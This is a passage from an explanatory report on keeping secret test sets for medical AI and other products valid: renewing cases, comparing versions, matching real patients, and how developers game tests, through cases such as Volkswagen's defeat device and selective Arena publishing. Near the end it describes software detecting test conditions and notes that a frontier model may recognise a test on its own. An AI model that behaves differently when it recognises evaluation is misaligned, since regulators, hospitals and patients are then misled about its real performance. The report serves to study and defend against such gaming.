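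Stricter scoring can widen the gaps between products' scores without new cases. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 easy prompts in families of four. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. Much of the wider gap is arithmetic. A model that gets each of four independent prompts right 96% of the time gets all four right 85% of the time, and at 98% it gets all four right 92% of the time. The stricter score is still useful to buyers, who care whether they can rely on a product every time.

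### Adding, replacing and retiring cases

MIDRC renews its collection by dividing each new batch of hospital images between the open and sequestered parts. Its *Real world assessment of AI performance towards accelerating development and clinical deployment* (2024) reports 309,270 imaging studies in total, and by February 2025 the collection had grown by another 83%.

New images aren't available for testing as soon as they arrive. At the 2024 count, MIDRC had released 172,889 studies, or 56% of the total, although about 80% should eventually become public. The rest of that 80% were presumably still going through checks.

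Adding new cases leaves the old ones in the set. A set of 1,000 cases that gains 200 a year will have 2,000 after five years, half of them more than five years old. If the holder also retires the oldest 200 each year, it will replace the whole set in five years. MIDRC draws a sample for each test, so it can instead leave out scans from obsolete machines without deleting them.

NIST has changed the kinds of photograph it uses to test software that judges whether a photograph of a face is good enough to use. Grother's slides set out a plan to rely on visa and border photographs, add a new collection from kiosks, and drop "wild" images, meaning pictures of people who weren't posing for an official photograph. The reason is probably that such software mostly checks passport and identity photographs, where people cooperate. The change makes the test more relevant, but scores from before and after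 it aren't comparable.

Artificial Analysis retires whole tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists 14 tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, that are no longer in its main index. The current version of the index uses nine. In its own knowledge test, Artificial Analysis also removed questions that were public or that models no longer got wrong, and corrected questions that were ambiguous or contained errors.

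Removing easy questions suits a ranking, but it would distort the measured accuracy of a medical product. Suppose a product finds 900 of 1,000 diseased patients, and 600 of those are so obvious that every product finds them. If the regulator drops those 600 from the test set, the product's measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%, which is lower than hospitals would see in practice. A regulator should retire cases because they are old or overused, as the FDA recommends for developers' own test sets, and not because products get them right.

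A holder can also prepare replacements in advance. Humanity's Last Exam removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search and, according to Scale AI, replaced some of them from a backup pool. The holder of a medical test set could have the same doctors label a reserve of scans along with the main set. The reserve labels would then reflect the same diagnostic habits, but the reserve scans would go out of date as fast as the main set.

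### Comparing scores across versions

A product's score can fall even though the product has improved, if some of the test cases have changed. For example, a holder might test a developer's first version on a 1,000-case set, then replace 500 of the cases before testing the second version.

| | 500 retired cases | 500 shared cases | 500 new cases | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 460 right | 450 right | Not tested | 91% |
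| Version 2 | Not tested | 465 right | 405 right | 87% |

The overall score has fallen by four points, but the score on the shared cases has risen from 90% to 93%. The overall score probably fell because the new cases are harder.

Because both versions answered the same 500 questions, the comparison is fairly precise. If version 2 corrected 25 of version 1's mistakes and made 10 new ones, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points. If each version had earned its score on a separate sample of 500 questions, the interval would include zero.

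Version 2 may have become tuned to the shared cases, though, because the developer has already received a score that depended on them. The shared cases also can't show how version 1 would have handled the new ones. If the holder still has version 1, it can run it on the new set to find out. Suppose version 1 gets 390 of the 500 new cases right, which brings its score on the whole new set to 84%. The change of test set then lowered the score by seven points, and the new version raised it by three.

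### Learning, potential and retention

Burgon and colleagues, who all work at the FDA, give names to these two quantities. They are concerned with adaptive devices, which developers retrain in distinct steps after release, often while updating the test data too. With S(M | D) for the score of version M on test set D:

learning = S(new version | new set) − S(old version | new set)

potential = S(old version | old set) − S(old version | new set)

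In the example, learning is 87 − 84 = 3 points and potential is 91 − 84 = 7 points. The change in the overall score is always learning minus potential, which here is −4 points. The loss is called "potential" because a harder set gives the product something to learn.

In one example, two products' scores both rise from 0.6 to 0.8. The first product has a learning of zero because its new test set was easier, while the second improved on data of unchanged difficulty. A regulator that saw only the two scores for each product could not tell which one had improved.

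The third measure, retention, is a weighted average of the new version's scores on all the earlier test sets. Each set has about 0.61 times the weight of the next newer one, so with four earlier sets, the latest has about 46% of the weight and the oldest about 10%. Low retention suggests that the product has got worse on patients it used to handle well, which matters if hospitals still see such patients. A holder needs the old cases to calculate retention, so it should archive them when it retires them.

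The researchers tried the measures on X-rays from MIDRC's open collection. They divided the images into populations by the part of the collection they came from and the type of X-ray equipment, then changed the mix of populations over an initial version and four updates. Each step had 1,050 patients for training, 150 for tuning and 300 for testing, and half of each group had the disease. They repeated every experiment 25 times and measured performance by AUC.

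In the first experiment, one population gradually replaced another. Potential was highest when the new population first appeared, learning stayed close to it, and both AUC and retention were fairly stable. The second experiment used the same data, but the researchers froze all but the last layer of the model, so it could adapt very little. AUC declined over the four updates, and learning never reached potential. Retention stayed steady, so the model had kept what it learned about the old patients but had not learned enough about the new ones.

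In the third experiment, which introduced two new populations in turn, someone who looked only at AUC would have preferred the wrong update. AUC was highest at the second update, but the test had become easier and potential was at its lowest. The next update introduced a harder population, and AUC fell slightly even though the model had learned a lot and its retention had risen.

This is good evidence that the measures can diagnose a change the researchers made themselves, but weaker evidence that they would work on a real device, where several things may change at once and nobody knows the cause beforehand. Real tests would also be noisier, because a developer usually has one new version to test rather than 25. At an AUC of 0.80, a single run on 300 patients has a margin of error of about five points.

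### A fixed set or a fresh one

A fixed test set makes comparison over time simple, because only the product can have changed. But each score reveals a little more about the set's contents, and the set grows steadily less like current practice. Burgon and colleagues describe the same trade-off between fresh data, which weaken the comparison between versions, and a fixed set, which makes overfitting more likely.

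In 2026, Artificial Analysis had to choose between keeping its index stable and updating it. In September, it explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable while developers released major new models. It then brought some changes forward because models were improving so quickly, and replaced the index again seven weeks later. By then, 60% of the index came from tests with private questions or answers. Artificial Analysis also launched a separate index that places models on one continuous scale over time.

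A regulator could keep a small fixed block of cases and never report the results on it, even as part of a total. Developers would then have no score to tune against, and the regulator could use the block to compare versions. A few hundred cases can support a useful comparison, as the example above suggests, but they would still become outdated as patients and equipment changed.

Keeping old products may be better than keeping old cases. NIST runs stored algorithms on new photographs, which links old and new tests even if the two share no photographs. Holders of medical test sets could do the same, but they would have to keep old software running and persuade developers to leave a copy.

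### Watching products in use

A holder also needs a way to find out that its test set is out of date. In September 2025 the FDA asked how hospitals and companies measure the performance of AI devices after sale, including which measures they use, where the data come from, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance drops. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data and guidelines among the things that can affect performance. It warns that static benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

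The document was a request for information and proposed no rules. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The American Hospital Association urged the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices. According to the trade magazine 24x7, it also said that rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients lack resources. If those hospitals can't take part, the monitoring data will come mainly from well-equipped ones.

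In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA's suggestions for monitoring these devices after sale, which include repeating benchmark tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of the output. Repeating a fixed test makes sense for software that keeps changing, but it would not detect a change in the patients.

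The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, notes that the FDA might need new legal powers for this monitoring and has been reluctant to make the trade in practice. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The most concrete result so far is a contract with ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive described the work in November 2026 as developing a way to measure devices over time in the hospitals that use them. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) adds that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and produce public dashboards. If data collection starts only after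 recruitment ends, the first full year of results will arrive in 2028.

The FDA also plans to finish its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which has been in draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists it among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

If a product's results in hospitals worsen while its secret-test score stays the same, the regulator has good reason to suspect that the test is out of date. Hospital data can't replace the test, though, because hospitals often investigate only the patients a product or doctor has flagged, and may never learn about those the product missed. Products are also used on different patients in different hospitals, so their results are hard to compare.

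### What renewal might cost

Few costs have been published, so any estimate is rough. Humanity's Last Exam had a prize pool of $500,000 for 2,500 questions, or $200 each, not counting the organisers' own work. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, reports on a recent contract that covers a million radiology exams, or $1.29 each. That money pays for developing a method in which language models judge written reports, so it isn't the price of a million expert labels.

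Replacing a fifth of NIFDC's eye set each year would mean labelling about 1,265 photographs. Under NIFDC's procedure, three doctors read each photograph, three senior readers review the 42% or so in dispute, and the rest are spot-checked, so the work would take about 5,450 readings. If each reading took two minutes and readers earned $150 an hour (both figures are assumptions), the labelling would cost about $27,000 a year, or $22 per photograph. At $200 per photograph, it would cost about $250,000 a year.

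Neither figure includes obtaining the photographs, removing patients' identities or storing the files. The lower figure also depends on NIFDC being able to keep using the readers who had already passed its exam. Lung scans would cost more, because a reader has to search a whole CT scan and mark every nodule. Correcting labels after a guideline changes should cost less, since the holder already has the images and may need to reread only one category.

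## Whether the test cases represent real use

A secret, current and correctly labelled test set can still give a misleading result, because its cases may differ from the patients that hospitals will use the product on. The simplest difference is in the proportion of patients who are sick. This changes how likely a positive result is to be correct, even if the product's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the hospital as in the test.

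### How common the disease is

Suppose a product has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 89%, the best figures on NIFDC's eye test, though each came from a different product. A holder tests it on 1,000 patients, 400 of whom have the disease, and a screening clinic then uses it on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom do.

| | Test set, 40% diseased | Clinic, 5% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients flagged | 344 of 400 | 43 of 50 |
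| Healthy patients flagged | 66 of 600 | About 105 of 950 |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 84% | 29% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are healthy | 91% | 99% |

The share of flagged patients who really have the disease is the positive predictive value (PPV). With p for the proportion of patients who have the disease,

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

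Healthy patients make up a much larger share of the clinic's patients than of the test set, so about seven in ten of the product's warnings there are false. A doctor who relied on the test report's positive predictive value (PPV), which says 84% of warnings are correct, would trust them far too much. The holder of the test set can prevent this by reporting the PPV at several disease rates, which requires no extra cases.

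Wang and colleagues wanted NIFDC's eye set to have about the same share of patients needing referral as the patient population. Retinopathy appears in 39.5% of their photographs, compared with the 24.7% to 37.5% they cite for Chinese people with diabetes. But other eye diseases are probably far more common in the set than in a diabetes clinic, and this can change which product looks better.

Of the photographs that don't call for referral, 64% show another eye disease and 9% are ungradable. On these photographs, product 1 had a specificity of 88% and product 2 had 82%. In a hypothetical clinic where those shares were only 10% and 5%, product 2's specificity would rise to about 93%, while product 1's would stay near 89%.

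### Testing on routine images

One way to get a realistic mix of cases is to include every patient seen over a given period. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues used all the appointments with images from North East London's diabetic eye screening programme in 2021 and 2022, which came to 202,886 appointments and about 1.2 million photographs.

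The researchers invited 25 companies whose products had, or might have, European approval for this use. Eight submitted software, which ran offline on a secure server. The study was in effect a sequestered test on routine patients, because none of the software had been trained on the photographs and the researchers kept the human grades separately.

Of the 201,438 appointments with complete grades, 24,479 (12%) showed disease that needed referral. These are the results, with ungradable appointments left out of every column except the share flagged:

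| Product | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Share of all appointments flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% | 16.9% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% | 26.1% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% | 18.5% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% | 33.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% | 22.1% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% | 39.4% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% | 47.0% |
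| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% | 32.7% |

Rudnicka and colleagues intended the software to clear low-risk patients and human graders to look at the rest. A false alarm then takes up grading time, so the low PPVs are less worrying than they would be if every flagged patient went straight to hospital. NEC's product would save about a quarter of the grading work and MONA about three-quarters, though MONA would miss more disease.

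Most of the missed cases were mild retinopathy with damage to the macula, the centre of the retina. Every product found at least 95% of the proliferative cases, the most dangerous kind. Of 18,887 referable cases in patients with good eyesight, each product missed between 5 and 24 that led to an urgent hospital referral.

Some choices between products are easy. EyeArt, for example, found more disease and raised fewer false alarms than Eyecheckup AI or DRISTi. A buyer could not have learned this from separate company studies on different patients.

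An earlier American comparison, *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021), was less encouraging. It tested seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images from 23,724 patients at Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. Each company sent its software on a computer that ran offline, and every machine was securely erased at the end of the study, which removed the risk of test images going back to the developer.

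Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84% when measured against the VA's original grades. Studies on selected images had reported much better results. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* cites a 2016 Google study with sensitivity above 96% and specificity above 93%. Lee and colleagues point out that many earlier studies removed poor-quality images or excluded patients with other eye diseases, and that software trained on one population can do worse on another.

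Part of the gap probably comes from differing definitions of a correct answer. The VA refers patients with any retinopathy, even mild, and anyone whose photographs are ungradable, while many health systems refer only from the moderate stage. The companies knew the VA's rule, but a product built for a higher threshold may still have missed many mild cases. The English results suggest the effect could be large, since counting mild and ungradable cases as referable there would have lowered MONA's sensitivity from 84% to about 58% with the same software and photographs.

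### How the clinic takes the picture

The algorithms' PPVs ranged from 25% to 39% in Atlanta and from 42% to 63% in Seattle. The VA's graders found retinopathy at similar rates in the two cities, 12.3% of appointments in Atlanta and 13.7% in Seattle. Lee and colleagues suggest that retinopathy was more common in Seattle, at 30% of patients against 15% in Atlanta, but those percentages include ungradable appointments.

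The larger difference was in picture quality. In Seattle 16.2% of appointments were ungradable, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta, where staff dilated every patient's pupils and retook poor photographs. The VA counted ungradable appointments as referable, so the algorithms had more appointments to flag correctly in Seattle. A test set that matched a clinic's patients but not how it takes photographs could still give the wrong result.

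### Routine labels and willing companies

Routine images come with labels that doctors made during ordinary care, which makes a very large test affordable, but these labels are less reliable than a specially made reference standard. In the London programme, a more senior grader reviews every photograph in which the first grader sees retinopathy, but only 10% of those the first grader considers clear. If software detects disease that the first grader missed, the test will usually count the detection as a false alarm.

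Lee and colleagues dealt with this by having three eye doctors regrade a sample of 735 appointments without seeing the original grades. A retina specialist settled disagreements. On this sample, the VA's graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. Only one algorithm did about as well on both measures. Two others were more sensitive, at 93%, but less specific.

One algorithm missed 26% of the proliferative cases, while the VA's graders missed none. The reported figures are consistent with 11 misses in 43 cases, a sample so small that the algorithm's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 40%. Even 15% would be dangerous, and far higher than the 4% missed by the worst of the English products. The holder of a test set could copy this design, using a large routine set to measure false alarms and a small regraded sample to check the labels.

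Neither study could compel companies to take part. Lee and colleagues promised anonymity and recruited five of 23 companies, while the English team published names and recruited eight of 25. Rudnicka and colleagues suspect that some companies stayed away for fear of a poor result. If so, the published figures are better than the market average, and only a body that can make the test compulsory could measure the difference.

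### Adding sick or difficult cases

Using every patient is wasteful when a disease is rare. If five people in 1,000 have it, a holder needs about 40,000 scans to get 200 diseased cases, and nearly all the labelling effort goes on healthy people. The usual solution is enrichment, which means including a higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see.

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers studies in which clinicians read radiology images with a product that marks suspicious spots. It allows enrichment and "stress testing", in which a company adds cases that clinicians find difficult. These cases must still fall within the product's intended use. For example, a company testing software that looks for colon polyps of many sizes could include more cases with small polyps.

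An enriched test set gives a misleading PPV, but the holder can calculate a realistic one with the formula above if the added cases resemble the diseased patients in a real clinic. Cases from specialist hospitals may well be more advanced and easier to spot.

The English results show how large this effect can be. Mild retinopathy with macular damage made up 76% of the referable cases. MONA found 80% of those, 98% of the moderate-to-severe cases and 97% of the proliferative ones. In a test set with equal numbers of all three types, its sensitivity would have been 92% instead of 84%. A holder that records the severity of each case can correct for this by weighting the results to match the mix of cases at a given clinic.

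Stress testing usually makes a product look worse than it would in practice. This does little harm when comparing products on the same cases, but the scores can't be used to estimate how many patients a hospital using the product would miss.

The FDA does not recommend choosing cases according to how the product performs on them. A company that built its test set from cancers an earlier version of its product had flagged would get a nearly perfect score. An outside holder can make a similar mistake with good intentions, by adding cases that current products get wrong. The set would then be harder for those products than for a new product whose errors did not influence the selection.

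### How many cases a small group needs

For radiology products of this kind, US regulations require enough test cases from each important group to estimate performance in that group with a confidence interval. A group can be, for example, patients with a second disease or scans from a certain type of machine. The regulations don't specify how many cases are enough, and the FDA says in its guidance that it doesn't expect statistically significant results for a group unless the company makes a specific claim about that group.

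The sequestered fifth of the 5,000-patient sample that Baughan and colleagues split would include only three or four American Indian or Alaska Native patients. If there were three and a product diagnosed all of them correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy in this group would run from 44% to 100%. If it diagnosed two correctly, the interval would run from 21% to 94%. A regulator could not determine from either result whether the product works for these patients. The estimate of sensitivity would be even weaker because only about half the sample had COVID-19, so it would rest on one or two patients with the disease.

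That sample represented a single delivery of images. MIDRC combines many deliveries, so its full collection has more patients from each group, but collecting enough at this rate would still take a very long time. An interval about ten points wide at a sensitivity of 85% requires about 200 diseased patients. To have that many American Indian or Alaska Native patients with disease in the sequestered part, MIDRC would need about 600,000 patients in total. Putting all patients from this group in the sequestered part would reduce the total to about 120,000, but would leave developers with none to train on. It makes more sense to seek out hospitals that treat many of these patients.

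The English study was so large because the researchers planned to report results by group. They calculated that they would need 200,000 appointments for the lower ends of the confidence intervals for proliferative disease to be within one percentage point of each other across the three main ethnic groups. Only 1,978 of the appointments in the final analysis, about 1%, showed proliferative disease.

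For the more severe disease, each product's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. False alarms varied much more, and the direction depended on the product. Among patients who didn't need referral, DRISTi flagged 54% of White patients and 38% of Black patients, while EyeArt flagged 36% and 48%. No single statement about whether such software favours one group would therefore be true of both products.

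Age often made a larger difference. DRISTi's false positive rate was 25% for people aged 30 to 44 and 66% for those 75 and over. MONA's sensitivity fell from 90% in people under 30 to 76% in the oldest group. Human graders also did worse on older patients, and Rudnicka and colleagues think this is probably because cataracts or small pupils led to poor images. Either product would perform worse than its average in a clinic with many elderly patients.

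### Differences between groups in face recognition

NIST had enough photographs to test much of the face recognition industry for differences in accuracy between demographic groups. In December 2019 it reported on nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using four collections with more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. Most of the algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others, and the size of the differences varied widely.

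An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. If software makes mistakes on 1% of 900 people from one group and 10% of 100 people from another, its overall error rate is 1.9%. Someone who saw only that figure would probably assume the software works well for both groups.

The 2019 results are seven years old and cover algorithms that developers have since replaced. But Singal's report on NIST's verification results from September 2026 still describes demographic disparities as persistent. Buyers can use results published by group to see which products to avoid, but publishing them hasn't eliminated the disparities.

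### Comparing a collection with the population

A holder can also check whether its whole collection resembles the people it is supposed to represent. Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, compared MIDRC's open collection with the 2020 US census, and the collection's COVID-19 patients with the CDC's case counts. By April 2023 the open collection had more than 55,000 patients from nine contributing sites.

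They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which summarizes the difference between two sets of proportions in one number. Let S be a group's share of the collection, T its share of the population, and M the average of the two. The distance is

JSD = √(½ Σ S log₂(S/M) + ½ Σ T log₂(T/M))

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. It is 0 if the two sets of proportions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

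As MIDRC's collection grew, its age distribution stayed at a fairly constant distance from those of the census and the CDC's case counts. Its racial distribution became almost equally distant from the two in August 2022. Black patients made up a substantially larger share of the collection than of either population. The CDC comparison is hard to interpret because race was missing for more than 30% of the CDC's cases and ethnicity for more than 40%. Race was also missing for about 10% of MIDRC's patients.

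The distance is useful for following a collection over time, but it is a poor measure of how well small groups are represented. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population but only 0.1% of a collection, and everyone else belongs to one other group. The distance is then about 0.06, almost the same as for a collection that is 56.5% women drawn from a population that is half women. The collection with 56.5% women would still give good results for both sexes, while the other might have almost no one from the small group. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that adding a measure for each group would be useful.

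The study measured the open part, but MIDRC balances the two parts when it divides them, so the sequestered part is probably similar for the larger groups. A close match to the census also isn't quite the right goal for a medical test, because people who have chest scans are older and sicker than the general population. A product for them should be tested on similar patients. A medical product at least has a stated group of intended patients to compare the test cases with, which a general-purpose AI model lacks.

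Test cases can match the demographics of real patients and still differ from them in other ways. Whitney and colleagues did not look at income, whether patients lived in a city or the countryside, or whether they went to a community or a university hospital. NIFDC's eye set had no photographs from community clinics, a gap that even a perfect match by age and sex would not have fixed.

*Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026), a paper for the think tank Paragon Health Institute, argues that demographic representation does not guarantee accuracy. A patient from a well-represented group can still have unusual anatomy, and images also vary with the machine and the technician's technique. Coleman proposes a voluntary check that would compare each new patient's image with those used to train and test the product, and warn the doctor if it was very different.

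This would address a weakness of averages, which don't tell a doctor whether the software will work on a particular patient. But the idea is still a proposal, and the software may read an unusual image correctly. It would also be awkward to combine with a secret test set, because the holder would have to run the comparison itself or release a summary of its images. A detailed summary could help developers tune their products to the test.

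### What stored images leave out

When software only advises a doctor, its accuracy on stored images may be very different from the doctor's accuracy when using it. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers. The software marks 86 of the same 100, including 12 of the 20 the radiologist missed. If the radiologist accepts half of those 12 marks and otherwise works as before, the radiologist finds 86 cancers with the software's help.

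But the software doesn't mark six of the cancers the radiologist would have found alone. If the radiologist comes to rely on the software and stops looking carefully at unmarked areas, they may miss those six, which would bring the total found back down to 80. The software's sensitivity on a secret test set is 86% whether or not this happens.

The FDA's guidance lists several things that can affect how clinicians respond to the software's marks, including when they appear, what they look like and how many there are. It recommends studies in which clinicians read the same kinds of cases with and without the software. If the software is meant as a second check, each clinician first reads the scan alone and then sees the marks. If the marks are available from the start, the clinician reads the same scans in two sessions, at least four weeks apart so that memory doesn't affect the result.

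An outside holder could supply the scans for such a study, but every participating clinician would then see the secret cases. Clinicians are also likely to behave differently, the FDA warns, when a test contains more disease or harder cases than they normally see. A trial in a working clinic avoids this problem, but may need an impractical number of patients if the disease is rare.

Tests on stored images come closer to real use when software clears patients without a doctor looking, as in the English proposal. Even then, the result depends on what staff do. Atlanta's photographers retook poor pictures, and a fixed set of images can't show whether a clinic would do the same when the software reports that a photograph is unreadable. Rudnicka and colleagues found that sending everyone with poor eyesight on an eye chart to a human grader, whatever the software's result, raised the lowest sensitivity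 for referable disease from 84% to 87%. Testing the software on images alone could not have revealed this improvement.

*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most evidence on AI for reading retinal images comes from accuracy studies rather than trials that measure patient outcomes. Lee and colleagues had one of the largest collections of routine images available, but they still recommended clinical trials of these products as hospitals adopt them, even after FDA approval.

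## How developers game a test they have not seen

A representative test set can still give misleading results if a developer sets out to beat it. The developer can write answers to known test questions into its product, program the product to behave differently during a test, publish only the best of many results, or sell a different product from the one it submitted. Each has happened, or allegedly happened, in a well-documented case. Keeping the test cases secret would have prevented only the first.

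### Known test content

eClinicalWorks sells software that doctors use to keep patients' records. After a 2009 law, the US government offered payments to doctors and hospitals that adopted certified record software. To get a certificate, a company had to declare that its product met the government's criteria and pass tests run by an accredited independent body.

One criterion required the software to be able to look up standardized drug codes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the government alleged that eClinicalWorks typed only the 16 codes needed for the test into its software, instead of programming it to retrieve any code from a complete database. The product could therefore pass without the ability the test was meant to measure.

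The company and three of its founders agreed in 2017 to pay $154.92 million. A developer at the company paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each. The settlement also covered claims that the company had paid kickbacks to customers who promoted its product, so the sum wasn't only for the 16 codes. The settlement resolved the allegations without a court determining liability.

For five years, eClinicalWorks also had to pay an independent organization to assess its software quality controls and report to the government twice a year. It had to warn customers promptly about safety problems, give them free software updates, and let them move their data to a competitor without penalty.

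A secret list of codes would have defeated this trick. If the testers had drawn 16 codes at random from a database of thousands, a product that handled only 16 would almost certainly have failed. A short secret test is much worse at catching smaller gaps, though. A product that handles 90% of all codes has about a 19% chance of getting 16 random ones right (0.9¹⁶). The testers would need 29 codes for a 95% chance of finding one it can't handle.

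Keeping the codes secret would not have exposed the other alleged faults. The government contended that the software kept an inaccurate log of users' actions, and sometimes failed to record orders for scans or to check for drug interactions. To find such faults, a tester has to use those functions in the situations where they fail. The claims reached court through a whistleblower, Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency. He received about $30 million of the settlement.

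### Recognisable test conditions

Before a car goes on sale in the United States, it has to pass a laboratory emissions test. The car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn while it stays in place, and a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. The standard city test covers 11.04 miles in about 31 minutes.

Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel engine that met the US limits on nitrogen oxides and would also sell well. They wrote software that recognised the test instead. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out the method from the engine computer's code and technical documents:

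1. When the engine started, the software checked whether the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure, were within set limits. If so, it assumed that a test might be under way and kept the emission controls fully on.
2. As the car moved, the software compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed. It stored upper and lower limits for up to seven patterns, several of which closely matched official tests.
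3. Once the car had strayed outside all the stored patterns, the software ruled out a test and changed how the engine ran.

A car that covered 11 miles in 11 minutes, for example, couldn't be on the city test. If Volkswagen's software mistook an ordinary drive for a test, the car only ran cleaner, but the opposite mistake would have exposed the scheme. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

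A secret speed pattern would have defeated the stored limits, but the software could still have detected the laboratory, because a car on rollers does not need to be steered. In 2014 Volkswagen's engineers added a check on the angle of the steering wheel and installed it in cars already on the road through a software update. They told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

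Other companies have exploited even simpler differences between the laboratory and the road. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors programmed some Cadillacs to use a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Testers never detected the excess emissions because they ran the official test with the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

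Contag and colleagues also found that the Fiat 500X cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The European laboratory test lasted about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test, but a timer doesn't strictly need to detect the test if it runs for longer than the test lasts.

Road tests exposed Volkswagen. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable emissions equipment. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes varied routes in California and a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State. The engineers also tested two of the cars on a dynamometer. On the road, one Volkswagen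 exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, WVU Today (2015) reported.

A road test works even if nobody knows how a car's software recognises the laboratory, because a car that regulators may measure on any ordinary drive can't pass by running clean only under special conditions. But the results are harder to interpret because traffic, hills and weather vary. In 2017 the United States still had no standards for testing the emissions of ordinary cars in use, according to WVU Today (2017), so a high reading on the road was a reason to investigate rather than proof of a violation. Volkswagen gave regulators innocent technical explanations for more than 18 months after the study.

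A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency warned all car manufacturers in a letter to expect extra tests under any driving conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use (EPA, 2015). The letter cites an existing regulation, so the agency apparently could have run such tests earlier.

The same weakness could affect medical software on a sequestered test set. The software could detect the test from conditions that would be unusual in a hospital, such as receiving 1,000 scans in an hour on a server with no internet connection. A dishonest developer could have its product average the answers of ten models in those conditions, and use only one model in hospitals to save computing costs. The score would then be accurate only for a version of the product that is never used on patients.

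NIST's rules make it harder for a product to detect a test. Its ban on software that remembers earlier photographs stops the product from counting them, and its time limits restrict how much extra computing the product can do. The holder of a medical test set could go further and feed stored scans into a hospital's normal workflow, with the hospital's agreement, but it would have to keep the invented patients out of real records. It would also have to change the dates in the files, because a scan from 2019 would stand out among this week's.

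These precautions assume that a developer has programmed the product to cheat, but a frontier model may recognise a test without being programmed to.

### Publishing the best of many

Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method turns millions of these votes into a score for each model. Developers can't write the answers into their models beforehand, because the questions don't exist until users ask them.

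Developers who have not seen a test can still choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers and found that the Arena leaderboard let developers test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 counting those in a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested 10.

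Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor whose models appear in the ranking, and the paper discloses this. The team submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model as a small experiment. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that such differences were within the expected statistical noise. That is true of the identical copies, whose 95% confidence intervals (about ±20 points) overlap. But a developer that can pick the higher score benefits from noise. If a developer's 27 versions were all equally good and Arena measured each one that imprecisely, the best score would be a little over 20 points too high on average.

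The paper's estimates of the benefit are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both come from simulations, and Arena objected that the spread between versions was arbitrary. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Its estimate seems more accurate for the part of the gain that comes from luck. Even 11 points could move a model up a place or two, since four models fell within a 17-point range.

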